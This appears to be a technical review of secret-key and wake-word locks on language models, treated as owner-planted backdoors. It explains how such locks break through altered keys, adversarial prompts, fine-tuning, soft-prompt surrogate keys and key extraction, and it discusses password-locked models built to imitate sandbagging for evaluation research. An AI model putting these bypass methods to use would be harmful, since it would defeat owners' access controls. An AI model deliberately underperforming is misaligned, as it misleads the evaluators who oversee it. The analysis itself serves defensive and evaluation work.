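# Secret-key and wake-word locks on language models: how they hold up against altered keys, further training and key recovery

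## What a trigger-based lock is and how it can fail

A trigger-based lock is training that makes a language model refuse or perform badly unless the prompt contains a chosen piece of text, the key. Different authors call the key a password, a key prompt, a wake word or a SUDO key. It may be a plain sentence, a greeting that includes the model's name, or a string of random characters. The model processes the key like any other text in the prompt.

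A language model consists of a large set of numbers, its weights, and a program that uses them to continue a text token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). Training means running examples through the model and adjusting the weights slightly each time to make the wanted continuation more probable. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. Most published locks are made by fine-tuning, and some change only an adapter, a small set of added weights that alters the model's behaviour and that the owner can attach or remove.

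Suppose a veterinary supplier has fine-tuned a model on its own dosing tables and chosen the key "copper lantern nine". A clerk types "How much of this wormer does a 30-kilogram dog need?" and the model returns "Please enter the key." The clerk types the question again with "copper lantern nine" in front of it, and the model returns the dose. Both the refusal and the dose are text that the weights made probable given the preceding words, and no separate program inspected the prompt.

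### The shared recipe

Nearly every lock of this kind rests on two sets of examples. One set pairs requests that contain the key with good answers, and the other pairs requests that lack the key with refusals or weak answers. Write x for a request, k for the key, y for the good answer and r for the refusal. Fine-tuning then looks for weights that make the following sum small, averaged over the examples:

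L(f(k + x), y) + L(f(x), r)

Here f is the model and L, the loss, measures how far its output is from the target. *Identity Lock* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which uses a wake word, treats the sum as two tasks learned together, answering and refusing. It leaves every keyless request paired with a good answer out of the mixture, because these would teach the model to answer anyone. *Key-Conditioned Orthonormal Transform Gating (K-OTG)* (2025), a later design that also scrambles the model's internal signals, starts from the same mix of keyed and unkeyed examples.

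The loss depends only on the model's outputs on the training examples. Nobody writes the intended rule, "compare the start of the prompt with the key", into the procedure, and many other rules would score equally well. A model would fit the veterinary supplier's data perfectly if it answered whenever a prompt contained "lantern", or whenever a prompt opened with three words unrelated to dogs.

An owner can narrow the choice by training on wrong-key examples, which pair an incorrect key with a refusal. *Secure Your Model* (Tang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024), which uses an ordinary sentence as the key, includes such examples. But training data can cover only a sample of the possible wrong keys. A ten-token key drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000 has 319,990 variants that differ from it in exactly one token, and more than 3.6 million reorderings if no token repeats. The model's response to wrong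 keys outside the sample depends on how it generalises, which the owner can find out only by testing.

### A backdoor in the owner's hands

Security researchers already called this construction a backdoor: a learned rule that changes a model's behaviour when a certain input, the trigger, appears. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes it as a learned conditional instruction to do what the attacker chose when a particular phrase appears. An attacker usually plants one by slipping examples into the training data. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, notes in its glossary that the trigger has to be rare in normal use. Otherwise the model would misbehave often enough to raise suspicion.

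A lock is a backdoor that the model's owner plants and uses. In an attack, a model that normally answers properly gives a harmful answer when the prompt contains the trigger, whereas a locked model gives the proper answer only when the trigger is present. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor4Good*, count access control among several beneficial uses of backdoors. They trace the idea of an owner's backdoor to a 2018 proposal for watermarking, in which the owner teaches a model an odd response to a secret input and later uses that response to prove where a copy came from.

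Li and colleagues write the general case as a function that returns U(x), the special behaviour, if an activation test A finds the trigger T in the prompt, and the ordinary output f(x) otherwise. They allow A to be anything from a string match to a learned classifier, so in theory a lock can have an exact test. But when a model learns the lock from examples, A is whatever regularity the training left in the weights.

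Researchers first developed tools for finding and removing backdoors to help people who worry that a model they downloaded has been tampered with. Because a trigger-based lock is similar to a backdoor, a thief with a locked model can use the same tools to try to learn the trigger or remove the rule.

### What owners and researchers use locks for

The most obvious use of a lock is to protect a valuable model. Tang and colleagues modeled theirs on the product keys of commercial software, with accidental release and theft in mind. Su and colleagues consider a company that fine-tunes a model on another firm's platform and reaches it through an API key, a credential that lets a program send requests to a hosted model. If that credential leaks, the thief still lacks the wake words. A watermark would only let the company show afterwards that the model was its own. He, Duddu and Asokan (2025), in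 *LOCKET*, imagine a commercial use in which a provider sells customers individual skills, such as mathematics or coding.

Other designers want to reserve sensitive knowledge for approved users while everyone shares one model. In *SudoLM*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) give the example of a licensed clinician who asks about prescription drugs and gets a refusal meant for the general public. Training and maintaining a separate model for each group would multiply the work. The researchers argue that an outside filter that picks acceptable responses may have nothing to pass on if the model mixes public and restricted material in every response. They therefore build the access control into the model, and say they designed the key "as a backdoor trigger".

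The remaining use is in safety testing. Evaluators test whether a model has dangerous abilities, and a model that underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging, would mislead them. Few natural cases are known. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) made artificial ones by training models to show an ability only when a password is present and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Imitation suits this purpose better than refusal, which would alert the tester to a hidden ability. The researchers can also enter the password to confirm that the ability is still there, which gives them a known result to check the evaluation against.

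Researchers still use password-locking. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used it in an exercise where one team of researchers tried to catch another team's models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses both password-locking and a "circuit-broken" variant meant to be harder to undo.

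In this last use, an outsider who restores the locked skill shows the evaluator that the testing method worked, whereas a company would consider its product broken. Greenblatt and colleagues use "unlocking" to mean restoring the locked behaviour without being given the key. The purpose of the lock also affects how to read the evidence, because the makers of password-locked models wanted a realistic stand-in for a hidden ability. As He and colleagues observe, they were not trying to build a lock that would withstand hostile prompts.

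### What the attacker holds

How strong a lock looks depends on the attacker's access. An attacker with black-box access can only send prompts and read answers, while one with white-box access has the weights and can inspect or retrain them. NIST defines both terms more narrowly. Its white-box attacker knows everything, including the training data, and it calls partial knowledge "gray-box". The difference matters here because the training data contains the key in plain text, and a thief who copies the weights may not have copied that data.

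A fine-tuning service lies between the two. The customer can change the model by uploading training examples but cannot look inside it, because the provider does the training and hosts the result without handing over the weights.

Attackers also differ in what they know and what they can access. Su and colleagues assume an attacker who knows that a phrase protects the model but not what the phrase is. He and colleagues consider a better-equipped attacker, who develops hostile prompts on a local copy of the locked model and then sends them to the hosted original. Sending the prompts takes only black-box access, but developing them requires the model's weights.

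### Four ways to fail

A near-miss key, which resembles the true key but differs in wording, order, position or completeness, may unlock the model. Examples are "brass lantern nine", "copper lantern" alone, or the whole phrase at the end of the question instead of the start. The attacker only needs to be able to send prompts and have some idea of what the key looks like. If a wake word is built around a product's name, the attacker can guess part of it from the name.

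A prompt without any key may also get the locked model to answer. In the mildest case, an ordinary user asks an ordinary question and the model answers it. In the harder case, someone writes an adversarial prompt, which is a text meant to get past a refusal. It might use an invented emergency, a series of worked examples or a string found by computer search.

Further training may remove the lock. The attacker collects some good answers, pairs them with keyless requests and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. This is the owner's training method with the keyless examples reversed. A fine-tuning service is enough if it accepts the data. *Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (El Feghali, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a structural weakness of every lock whose key is prompt text, because the skill is still in the weights and training can attach it to prompts without a key. Tang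 and colleagues mention a variant in which the attacker trains the model to accept a new key that the attacker chooses.

Finally, the attacker may recover the key or the hidden behaviour from the model itself. They could extract the key from training examples the model has memorised, search for a surrogate (a different string with the same effect), or draw out the locked answers by altering the model's internal signals while it runs. Most of these methods require access to the weights. A recovered key does more lasting damage than a single successful prompt because anyone who has it can share it, and it unlocks every copy of the model with the same lock.

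An approved user can also get around the lock by giving the key to a friend, but all shared secrets, including passwords, have this weakness.

### How a password check differs

A website's login program decides whether to let someone in by comparing what they typed with a stored record. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US government's rules for such programs, require the program to check the entire password and to limit the number of failed attempts. They allow it to accept small errors, such as a stray space at the end or the wrong case in the first letter. A programmer wrote in those exceptions and can list every input the program will accept, whereas the owner of a locked model has no such list of the inputs that will unlock it.

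The website also stores a hash instead of the password. A hash function turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, but changing one character produces a string that looks unrelated. Computing a hash is easy, but someone who has only the hash must in practice guess texts and hash each one until one matches.

NIST asks for a hash function that is deliberately slow to compute, which slows every guess by a thief who has copied the password file. It also asks for a salt, a value stored with each password and mixed in before hashing, so that two users with the same password have different records. A learned lock has no equivalent of these protections. Training runs the key itself through the model repeatedly, and this partly determines the final weights. No designer has set in advance how hard it is to recover the key, so that difficulty has to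 be measured by experiment.

A password is also easier to replace than the secret in a learned lock. A website overwrites one record, while the owner of a learned lock has to retrain the model and withdraw the old copies. Some newer designs therefore don't rely on the language model's learned responses to decide whether to unlock. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (Shaaban and Elmahallawy, 2026) uses a separate component that reads the key and selects an adapter.

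Still, the password check runs outside the model, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the check or its limit on failed attempts. People use learned locks because a lock in the weights is copied along with them.

### The measures

Refusal rate is the share of prompts in a given set that the model refuses, so interpreting it requires knowing the set. An owner wants it near 100 per cent for locked requests with no key or a wrong one, and near zero for requests with the right key and requests that were never meant to be locked.

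Leakage without the key is the share of locked requests that the model answers although no key was given. Leakage and the refusal rate need not add up to 100 per cent, because some responses may be neither refusals nor proper answers. If a model refuses 188 of 200 locked requests, answers 9 properly and responds to 3 with gibberish, its refusal rate is 94 per cent and its leakage is 4.5 per cent. Where the locked model imitates a weaker one, there may be no refusals to count, so researchers compare test scores with and without the password. Guessing sets a floor under these scores, which is 25 per cent on questions with four options.

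Performance with the key is the model's score on its intended task when the prompt contains the right key. The fair baseline is the same model fine-tuned on the same task without a lock, since the gap between the two scores is the performance that legitimate users lose because of the lock.

All of these are averages, but an attacker needs only one wrong key that works. If a model refuses 99 per cent of wrong keys, an attacker who tries a hundred will find, on average, one that unlocks it.

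## Key prompt protection: a sentence as the key, with wrong keys in the training data

Tang and colleagues published one of the first locks for language models, called key prompt protection, in June 2024. Their tests are now dated because they mainly used FLAN-T5, a 2022 model trained to follow instructions, and Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot from 2023 with about seven billion weights, both far weaker than current models. The method itself is less dated, and later designers still compare their own locks with it.

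The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA weights partly motivated this work. The researchers propose giving each approved recipient a copy with its own key, so that a leaked key unlocks only one copy and shows whose it was. This helps trace a leak but contains it less than it might seem, because a thief with one unlocked copy has the whole model.

### The training recipe

The owner samples 5 per cent of the task's training data and puts each sampled example into a new training set twice, once with the true key before the request and the right answer after it, and once with an invalid key and a fixed refusal. With 100,000 original examples, the new set would have 10,000. The owner then fine-tunes only a small adapter on this set.

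In the notation used earlier, with k′ for an invalid key and ρ for the number of wrong-key examples per true-key example, training minimises

L(f(k + x), y) + ρ · L(f(k′ + x), r)

The second term uses an invalid key, whereas the basic recipe uses no key there. The model therefore can't fit the training data by answering whenever any odd sentence comes before the question.

When ρ is 1, as in the team's chatbot test, answers and refusals carry equal weight. A smaller ρ gives refusals less weight. At zero, the second term vanishes, leaving ordinary fine-tuning with the key sentence in front of each request, which does not lock the model. A very large ρ can push the model towards refusing people who have the key.

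Teaching the model to refuse without the key took little data. With a sample of only 0.5 per cent, FLAN-T5's score without the key fell below 5 on a scale of 100. Larger samples mainly narrowed the gap between the locked model, used with its key, and the unprotected one. Li and colleagues similarly found that 10 to 20 examples containing the trigger were enough to install a working access-control trigger in two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Varying the trigger's length from 5 to 30 tokens had little effect on how reliably it worked, except on Gemma 2 9B, where very short triggers were less stable. The owner can therefore use a long key with almost no loss of reliability, but whether it adds security depends on how much of it the model uses.

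### Scores with and without the key

| Model and task | Measure | With the key | Without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5, summarising chest X-ray reports | ROUGE-L | 36.66 | 2.91 |
| FLAN-T5, translating books | BLEU | 41.62 | 12.60 |
| Vicuna-7B, answering questions about a passage | F1 | 87.69 | 30.25 |

All three measures compare the model's output with a reference text and run from 0 to 100. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, BLEU counts the short phrases they share, and F1 here measures the overlap in individual words.

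The lock works best on summarising. The unprotected FLAN-T5 scored 38.15, about a point and a half more than a legitimate user gets with the key, and a user without the key gets almost nothing. Rewording the instruction in three ways made little difference.

Vicuna's result on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, is much worse for the owner. A refusal shares hardly any words with a correct answer, so it should score close to zero. If the refused questions scored zero and Vicuna did as well on the others as it does with the key, it answered roughly a third of the questions without a key. The translation score of 12.60 doesn't show what share of requests Vicuna answered, because BLEU is not an average over sentences. But BLEU stayed between 12 and 14 in every keyless test, well above what consistent refusal would produce.

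The researchers also tried 500 questions from MedQuAD, a medical collection that was not in the training data. Without the key, the model refused 82 per cent of them, so about 90 got through. In a separate test, a chatbot, Baize 7B, refused all 20 keyless questions that the researchers tried by hand. That is a small sample, and a model that fails to refuse one keyless question in ten would still pass such a test about 12 per cent of the time.

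One experiment gave FLAN-T5 two keys, one for translation and one for summarising. Each key unlocked only its own task. With just the translation key, translation scored 42.09 and summarising 2.60. He et al. later wrote that no earlier password lock had shown support for several features, which overlooks this result. The experiment was small, though, and its two tasks look nothing alike. Using two keys to separate more similar tasks, such as algebra and statistics, would be a harder test.

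### Which words of the key count

The main key was the sentence "This is a safety trigger kept model safe". To find out how the model recognises it, Tang and colleagues used integrated gradients, a method that estimates how much each input token contributes to an output. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding. The method starts from an all-zero embedding, moves in a straight line to the real one, and measures along the way how strongly the output responds to a small change in the input. For input token i and output token j,

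I_j(w_i) = δ_i · (1/m) · Σ ∂f_j(w_base + (k/m)δ_i) / ∂w_i, summed over k = 1 to m

where w_base is the all-zero starting point, δ_i is the distance from it to the real embedding w_i, and k here only counts the steps. The team used m = 5, a coarse approximation. They then reduced each token's result to one number, averaged it over the output, and scaled the scores so that all the tokens in a prompt add up to 1.

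The key's words together received 0.03 of the total on X-ray reports in the unprotected model and 0.27 in the locked model. Their share rose from 0.01 to 0.59 on translation and from 0.05 to 0.14 on SQuAD, so the training made the answer depend on the key. The differences between tasks are less informative, since the key makes up nearly half of a one-sentence translation prompt but only a small part of a prompt with a long SQuAD passage.

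The scores were also uneven within the key, so the team tested a shorter key built from the words that seemed to matter. This key, "This trigger safety model safe", drops three of the eight words and swaps two others, yet it worked nearly as well as the full sentence on X-ray reports. A three-word version, "is model safe", did not restore full performance. Training with wrong keys had evidently not taught the model to require the whole sentence in the right order. The researchers call this a potential risk and leave the remedy to future work.

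The chatbot example may contain another nearly correct key. The stated key for Baize is the same eight-word sentence, but the printed conversation opens with "This is a safe key kept model safe", and the chatbot answers. Either the text or the illustration contains an error, or the lock accepted a wrong key without anyone noticing.

One key they tried was not a sentence but a 32-character string produced by MD5, an old hash function. It protected the model as well as the sentence keys did, and performance with the key was almost identical to the unprotected baseline (38.06 against 38.15). The string has no cryptographic role, since the model processes it as ordinary text. It is the MD5 hash of the letter "a", so anyone trying well-known hashes would find it quickly.

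### Wrong keys outside the training set

A more recent experiment systematically tests what wrong-key examples can do. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) studied a different problem, training data that mixes a wanted habit with an unwanted one, such as flattering the user. They attached the unwanted habit to a prompt that asks for it, then added a condition that it should apply only when the word "dziew" is present. The key here unlocks behaviour that the developer would rather contain.

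In most of the six set-ups, 3,750 of the 5,000 training examples carried the true password, 938 carried a wrong one and 312 had none. The wrong passwords came from a pool of 24 words, and the team tested the finished models on nine others.

On a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, the flattery score was 75.1 out of 100 with the true password, 22.5 with none, and between 21.9 and 27.1 with the nine unfamiliar words. When the habit was writing in capital letters, the score was 87.2 with the true password and at most 6.6 with any alternative. The models treated an unfamiliar wrong word much like a missing one, as this kind of training intends.

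Altered forms of the true password were less reliable. Writing it in capitals raised flattery to 28.8, and putting it in square brackets raised it to 39.6, with a 95 per cent interval from 21.4 to 68.0. With only three training runs, an interval that wide suggests that the bracketed password largely worked in one run and failed in the other two. An owner who trained and tested only one model could have seen either result.

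The choice of key also favoured the lock. Dymkiewicz and colleagues chose "dziew" because it separated best from the alternatives in preliminary trials. It is a single rare token, with far fewer close neighbours than a sentence of everyday words.

### Three attacks on the stolen weights

Tang and colleagues tested their lock against a thief with white-box access, who has the weights of FLAN-T5 and can retrain it. The thief knows how the lock works but has neither the key nor the original training data. The thief instead uses similar data, replacing the X-ray reports with summarised health questions from patients and the book translations with a public English–German set. The thief has as many examples as the owner used to install the lock. For comparison, the researchers repeated each attack with the original data.

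The first attack, plain fine-tuning on requests and good answers with no key, broke the lock. On X-ray reports, the model without a key scored 2.91 before the attack and 25.12 after fine-tuning on the substitute data, compared with 36.66 for a legitimate user. The attacker thus recovered about two thirds of the difference. Even fine-tuning on the original data left a visible loss in performance.

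In the second attack, the thief searches for a surrogate key. The thief freezes the model's weights, places a soft prompt in front of each request, and trains the soft prompt to make the model give the right answers. A soft prompt is a series of adjustable embeddings that need not correspond to any words. The scores were well below those with the true key, and the researchers conclude that extracting the key is difficult.

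In the third attack, the thief picks a new key, "A new safe key to bypass the protection", and fine-tunes the model to give good answers after it. This also reduced performance considerably, particularly with the substitute data.

The team argues from these results that anyone who gets around the lock ends up with a damaged model. They concede that the lock can be broken, so the protection depends on the damage that breaking it causes.

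### Would a stronger attacker pay the same price?

The surrogate-key attack leaves every weight unchanged, so the true key would still give a score of 36.66. A low score with the surrogate key means that the search stopped at a poor substitute, not that the attack damaged the model. If the soft prompt has at least as many positions as the key has tokens, one possible solution is the key's own embeddings, which would give full performance. A longer search or more data might get closer to that solution.

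Defenders against malicious backdoors use the same method. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) trains a soft prompt to imitate an unknown trigger in a frozen model, then fine-tunes the model so that the soft prompt no longer has any effect. A thief who wants to open a lock needs only the first step, and can then put the soft prompt before every request. The thief needs some good answers to train the soft prompt on, because a locked model produces only refusals without its key.

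The losses from fine-tuning are harder to interpret, because the researchers compare the attacked models with the protected one but not with an unlocked model given the same training. Patients' questions are poor training data for summarising X-ray reports, so an unlocked FLAN-T5 might also have got worse at the task after training on them. In that case, the drop from 36.66 to 25.12 would come from the thief's data and not from the lock. The loss with the original data is better evidence for the researchers' view, though it too could reflect how the attack was run.

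They set aside the case where a thief has the original training data as unrealistic, arguing that such a thief could train a model instead of stealing one. That is reasonable for a small model whose skill came from a fine-tuning set, but much less convincing for a large one, whose skills come mostly from pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training on general text. A thief can't build a large model from a few hundred good answers, but may be able to unlock one with them. Greenblatt and colleagues found that a handful of demonstrations could be enough to unlock password-locked models.

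In the recent paper *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, however, fine-tuning only partly restored the hidden skill of two password-locked Mistral models. Adapter training brought one to an average accuracy of 39 per cent and the other to 21 per cent, with large differences between trials, and retraining all the weights did worse. Five worked examples in the prompt, with no training, brought the same models to 58 and 51 per cent, so the skill was intact and fine-tuning took more effort to recover less of it.

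Some attackers may not need data for the locked task. Public instruction sets pair keyless requests with helpful answers, which is the format of the first attack, so training on them might weaken a refusal. Neither of the two experiments below measured that. They tested whether further training erases a secret trigger, which would stop a key from working but wouldn't open the lock. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that two passes of adapter training on public instruction sets completely erased one type of ownership fingerprint, a secret trigger that makes a model give an identifying reply. Li and colleagues found that their triggers often survived training on ordinary instructions, while training on code weakened some of them.

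An attacker can also get past the lock without retraining the model. He et al. rebuilt this type of lock and bypassed it with adversarial prompts, including some developed on a different local model. Simple pleas, such as claiming that the world is about to end, did not work. When an optimised prompt works, it leaves the weights unchanged and so avoids the damage that retraining can do to the model.

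## SudoLM: a random string as the key to restricted knowledge

SudoLM, which Liu and colleagues presented at the ACL language-processing conference in July 2025, locks only part of a model's knowledge, whereas key prompt protection locks the whole model. A model with SudoLM's lock refuses questions about a restricted subject, such as medicine, unless the system prompt contains the key, and it answers all other questions for everyone. The system prompt is text that a chat program places before the user's first message, usually to give the operator's instructions.

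The team tested the lock on Meta's open models Llama 2, in versions with 7 and 13 billion weights, and Llama 3, in a version with 8 billion. All are far weaker than current models.

### A key made of random tokens

To make a SudoLM key, the owner draws ten random numbers from the model's vocabulary, the numbered list of tokens it can read and write, and converts them to text. The published example begins "nuevaidge Formula produceÓqa means" and continues with fragments of several languages and alphabets.

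Liu and colleagues wanted a key that doesn't change the question's meaning and that outsiders can't guess. An ordinary sentence, such as Tang and colleagues' key, is easier to guess than a random string because an attacker might think to try its words.

### Training by preference

The basic recipe for a lock trains the model on one target response per prompt, whereas SudoLM uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model to favour one of two responses.

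| Request | Preferred response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted subject, with the key | Full answer | Refusal |
| Restricted subject, no key | Refusal | Full answer |
| Any other subject | Full answer | Refusal |

As before, x is the request, k the key, y the full answer and r the refusal. Write f(y | k + x) for the probability that the model gives to the answer y after the key and the request, and f_ref for the same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The loss for a restricted request with the key is then

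−log σ( β log [f(y | k + x) / f_ref(y | k + x)] − β log [f(r | k + x) / f_ref(r | k + x)] )

The first fraction measures how much more probable training has made the answer, and the second does the same for the refusal. The function σ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model can drift from the frozen copy. At the start of training, both fractions equal 1, so σ gives 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the loss falls to 0.49 when the answer becomes ten times more probable and the refusal ten times less probable.

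For a restricted request without the key, the formula omits k and swaps y and r, so the same calculation favours refusing. The total loss that Liu and colleagues print has no term for this case, but their description of the training data includes such examples. Without them, nothing would teach the model to refuse.

The SudoLM paper describes no training examples with a wrong key. The training contrasts the true key with no key, so a model could in principle fit the data by answering whenever the system prompt contains gibberish.

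### Leakage behind a high F1 score

For the medical lock, the team used about 7,320 patient-doctor exchanges from an online forum and kept a fifth for testing. To check that the model still answered non-medical questions, they used 1,000 written by GPT-4.

In the other experiment, the researchers locked individual facts. They used TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, whom no model can have read about in pretraining. The researchers first fine-tuned each model until it had memorised the answers about all 200 authors, then locked the 400 questions about 20 of them.

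SudoLM scores its locks by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of the model's full answers that it was supposed to give, and recall is the share of requests that should get a full answer and did. This F1 is different from the word-overlap score used for Vicuna. The medical lock on Llama 3 scored 99.83 out of 100.

F1 barely reflects leakage when the model should answer most of the test requests. On TOFU, a model with no lock scores 95.24. Liu and colleagues don't report leakage without the key, but it follows from their precision and recall. The TOFU test had 4,400 requests: 3,600 about unrestricted authors, 400 about restricted authors with the key, and the same 400 without it. Llama 2 7B had a recall of 97.43 per cent, so it answered 3,897 of the 4,000 requests it should have answered. Its precision was 98.26 per cent, so it also gave full answers to 69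 of the 400 restricted requests without the key, or 17 per cent.

| Model | Medical: F1 | Medical: leakage | TOFU: F1 | TOFU: leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lock | 75.00 | 100% | 95.24 | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 99.75 | 0.75% | 97.84 | 17% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100 | 0% | 98.97 | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.83 | 0.5% | 97.06 | 11% |

These percentages count full answers whether or not they were correct. The medical lock blocked nearly all full answers to forum questions, while the TOFU lock often failed on two of the three models. The team apparently tested TOFU on the same 400 questions it had trained the models to refuse, which should have made refusing easier. One likely reason is that a model can recognise a medical question by its subject, but can tell a restricted invented author from an unrestricted one only by name.

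### Effects on other abilities

With the key, the locked Llama 3 scored 92.5 on the medical questions, where GPT-4 graded its answers against the doctors' replies. The same model after ordinary fine-tuning scored 91.8, so the lock did not lower scores for legitimate users. The original Llama 3 scored 81.2, and anyone without the key could download and use it instead, so the medical task demonstrates the mechanism but protects little. The data about invented authors is closer to a company's private data.

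The lock had little effect on general benchmark scores. Without the key, the medical version of Llama 3 scored 63.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and 82.1 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, compared with 65.2 and 83.1 for the original model. Ordinary fine-tuning on the medical data lowered the scores to 64.3 and 82.6, which accounts for much of the loss.

Liu and colleagues take these results as evidence that the lock is harmless, but the MMLU scores also cast doubt on how much it locks. Clinical knowledge, college medicine and professional medicine are all MMLU subjects and make up about a twentieth of the questions. A model that refused all these questions without its key should score roughly three points lower, yet Llama 3 scored 63.9 with and without the key. The two Llama 2 models show the same pattern.

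The scoring method probably explains this. Evaluators usually compare the probabilities that a model gives to the letters A, B, C and D, which leaves it no way to refuse. If the team did the same, the medical knowledge was still available to anyone who asked in that format and could see the probabilities. A breakdown by subject would show whether this is right, but the team reports only the overall score.

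### How many keys there are

Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the number of possible ten-token keys is

32,000^10 ≈ 1.1 × 10^45, or about 150 bits

Llama 3 has 128,256 tokens, which gives

128,256^10 ≈ 1.2 × 10^51, or about 170 bits

Each bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 150-bit key is one of about 2^150. Shaaban and Elmahallawy use keys of 20 letters and digits, which gives 62^20 possibilities, or about 119 bits. SudoLM has somewhat fewer possible keys than the formula gives, because different token sequences can produce the same text, but the difference hardly matters. An attacker who tried a million keys a second would need more than 10^31 years to try every possible Llama 2 key.

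This arithmetic counts the keys that the owner could have chosen. The difficulty of guessing depends on how many strings open the lock, which may be far more than one. Suppose the model responded only to the first three tokens of the key. An attacker making a million guesses a second could try all 32,000^3, or about 3.3 × 10^13, combinations in about a year. If any single token from the key were enough, roughly one random ten-token string in 320 would open the lock.

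### The key-guessing test

The team tested wrong keys on each model by replacing the true key with random strings, ten each of 5, 10 and 20 tokens, and asking restricted questions. Every model refused every question in both the medical and the TOFU experiments.

This result is useful, particularly because the training apparently included no wrong keys. It rules out the simplest shortcut, in which any gibberish in the system prompt unlocks the model, and supports the claim that blind guessing is hopeless. But thirty strings can't exclude a low rate of accidental matches. If one random string in twenty unlocked the model, there would still be about a one-in-five chance that none of the thirty did.

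Liu and colleagues draw a much stronger conclusion, that SudoLM "strictly requires an exact key match, with no approximation". To test that, they would have had to alter the true key. They drew their wrong keys at random instead, and the chance that even one of the ten-token strings for Llama 2 differed from the true key in only one position is about 3 in 10^39. The reported test therefore can't show how the model responds to near-miss keys.

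Even if the lock were so crude that any one token from the key could open it, the test would probably have produced the same perfect refusals. The thirty strings contain 350 tokens in total, and the chance that these included any of the key's ten tokens was about 10 per cent for Llama 2 and 3 per cent for Llama 3.

Testing slightly altered keys would have been better and taken no more work. An owner who knows the key can make 29 variants, ten that each drop one token, ten that each replace one, and nine that each swap two neighbouring tokens. Tang and colleagues' lock opened for an altered key even though its training data included wrong keys. Researchers have since directly measured how other models respond to partial and reordered triggers.

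The refusals are also hard to reconcile with the leakage on TOFU. Llama 2 7B answered 17 per cent of restricted questions with no key, but none with a wrong one. A random string in the system prompt may have made the model more likely to refuse, or the guessing test may have used fewer or easier questions. The researchers don't discuss the discrepancy. Taken at face value, their figures mean an attacker would do better to leave the key out than to guess it.

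### Near-miss keys in later locks

Later experiments on related designs show why keys that almost match the real one need separate testing. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026), which used the password "dziew" for its lock, suggested that a provider could safeguard the lock by deleting the password from unauthorised users' requests. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) describes a follow-up in which researchers rebuilt the lock and forbade the exact password, but let users type anything else.

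The true password raised the model's danger score by at least 0.10 compared with no password, the threshold for a working lock, in five of six combinations of model and task. Altered spellings such as "[dziew]" and "DZIEW", along with some wrong passwords, raised the score by 0.14 to 0.55 above the base model's. Even with a filter that standardised the spelling before blocking the password, near-spellings still opened the lock on a Qwen model, and almost any variant did on a Gemma model.

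Shaaban and Elmahallawy got the opposite result with their separate key-reading component. It rejected the first ten characters of a key, a key without its last character, a key with upper and lower case reversed, and a key with a Latin letter replaced by an identical-looking Cyrillic one. It also rejected the true key when they moved it to the middle or end of the prompt. But they had trained the component on damaged keys, and it reads the key as one special token in a fixed position. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a language model would reject altered keys when it has to recognise a key of ten ordinary tokens itself.

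### Where the key goes

Liu and colleagues say the key has to be in the system prompt and support this with one example, in which a patient asks whether to worry about teeth that feel rough after whitening. SudoLM answers when the key is in the system prompt and refuses when there is no key. Another copy of Llama 3, trained with the key in the user's instruction, comments on the string's mixture of languages and starts to translate the fragments.

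This is one response from one model, and it concerns where the key was placed during training. It doesn't show what would happen if someone typed the finished SudoLM's key into the user's message. It also can't establish a general rule, since Tang and colleagues' keys worked when placed directly before the request. The training on the instruction version may have failed to teach the model the connection.

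The position matters because it determines who can insert the key. Anyone who runs a downloaded model can write the system prompt, and so can many programmers who use a hosted one. In an ordinary chat product, the operator writes it. A hospital using SudoLM this way might have its software check a doctor's login and then insert the key out of the doctor's sight. Access would then depend on the login check, and the key would only signal to the model that the doctor had passed it.

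Hiding the key in the system prompt doesn't guarantee that it stays secret. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that a model's harmless outputs carry some information about a secret in its prompt, even when the model refuses to reveal it. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train an attacking model that extracted full US Social Security numbers from agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment didn't involve SudoLM, and a nine-digit number holds at most 30 bits, a fifth as much as a SudoLM key for Llama 2. But the result suggests that a doctor with legitimate access to the answers might also work out the key.

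### One key and two levels of access

The *SudoLM* paper acknowledges that a leaked key would expose the restricted knowledge and give outsiders control the owner never intended. It leaves protecting keys to policy and technical safeguards outside the model. *sudoLLM* (2025), a different system with a similar name, likewise depends on ordinary user authentication.

They also list the fixed key as a limitation. All approved users share it, so when a doctor leaves a hospital, the hospital can't revoke that doctor's access without retraining the model and giving everyone else a new key. In Shaaban and Elmahallawy's design, the owner can replace a key by retraining only the small component that reads it.

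SudoLM has only two levels of access, so a pharmacist and a surgeon who both have the key can access the same knowledge. Liu and colleagues propose several keys for different groups as future work. El Feghali and colleagues have since built a small model with three private levels, each including the ones below it, but their key rearranges the model's weights and never appears in the prompt.

They name SudoLM among the locks that fine-tuning should open, but they infer this from Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments and didn't attack SudoLM itself. No one has yet measured how many answers it would take to unlock its medical knowledge or what it knows about invented authors.

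## Identity Lock: when a synonym of the wake word works

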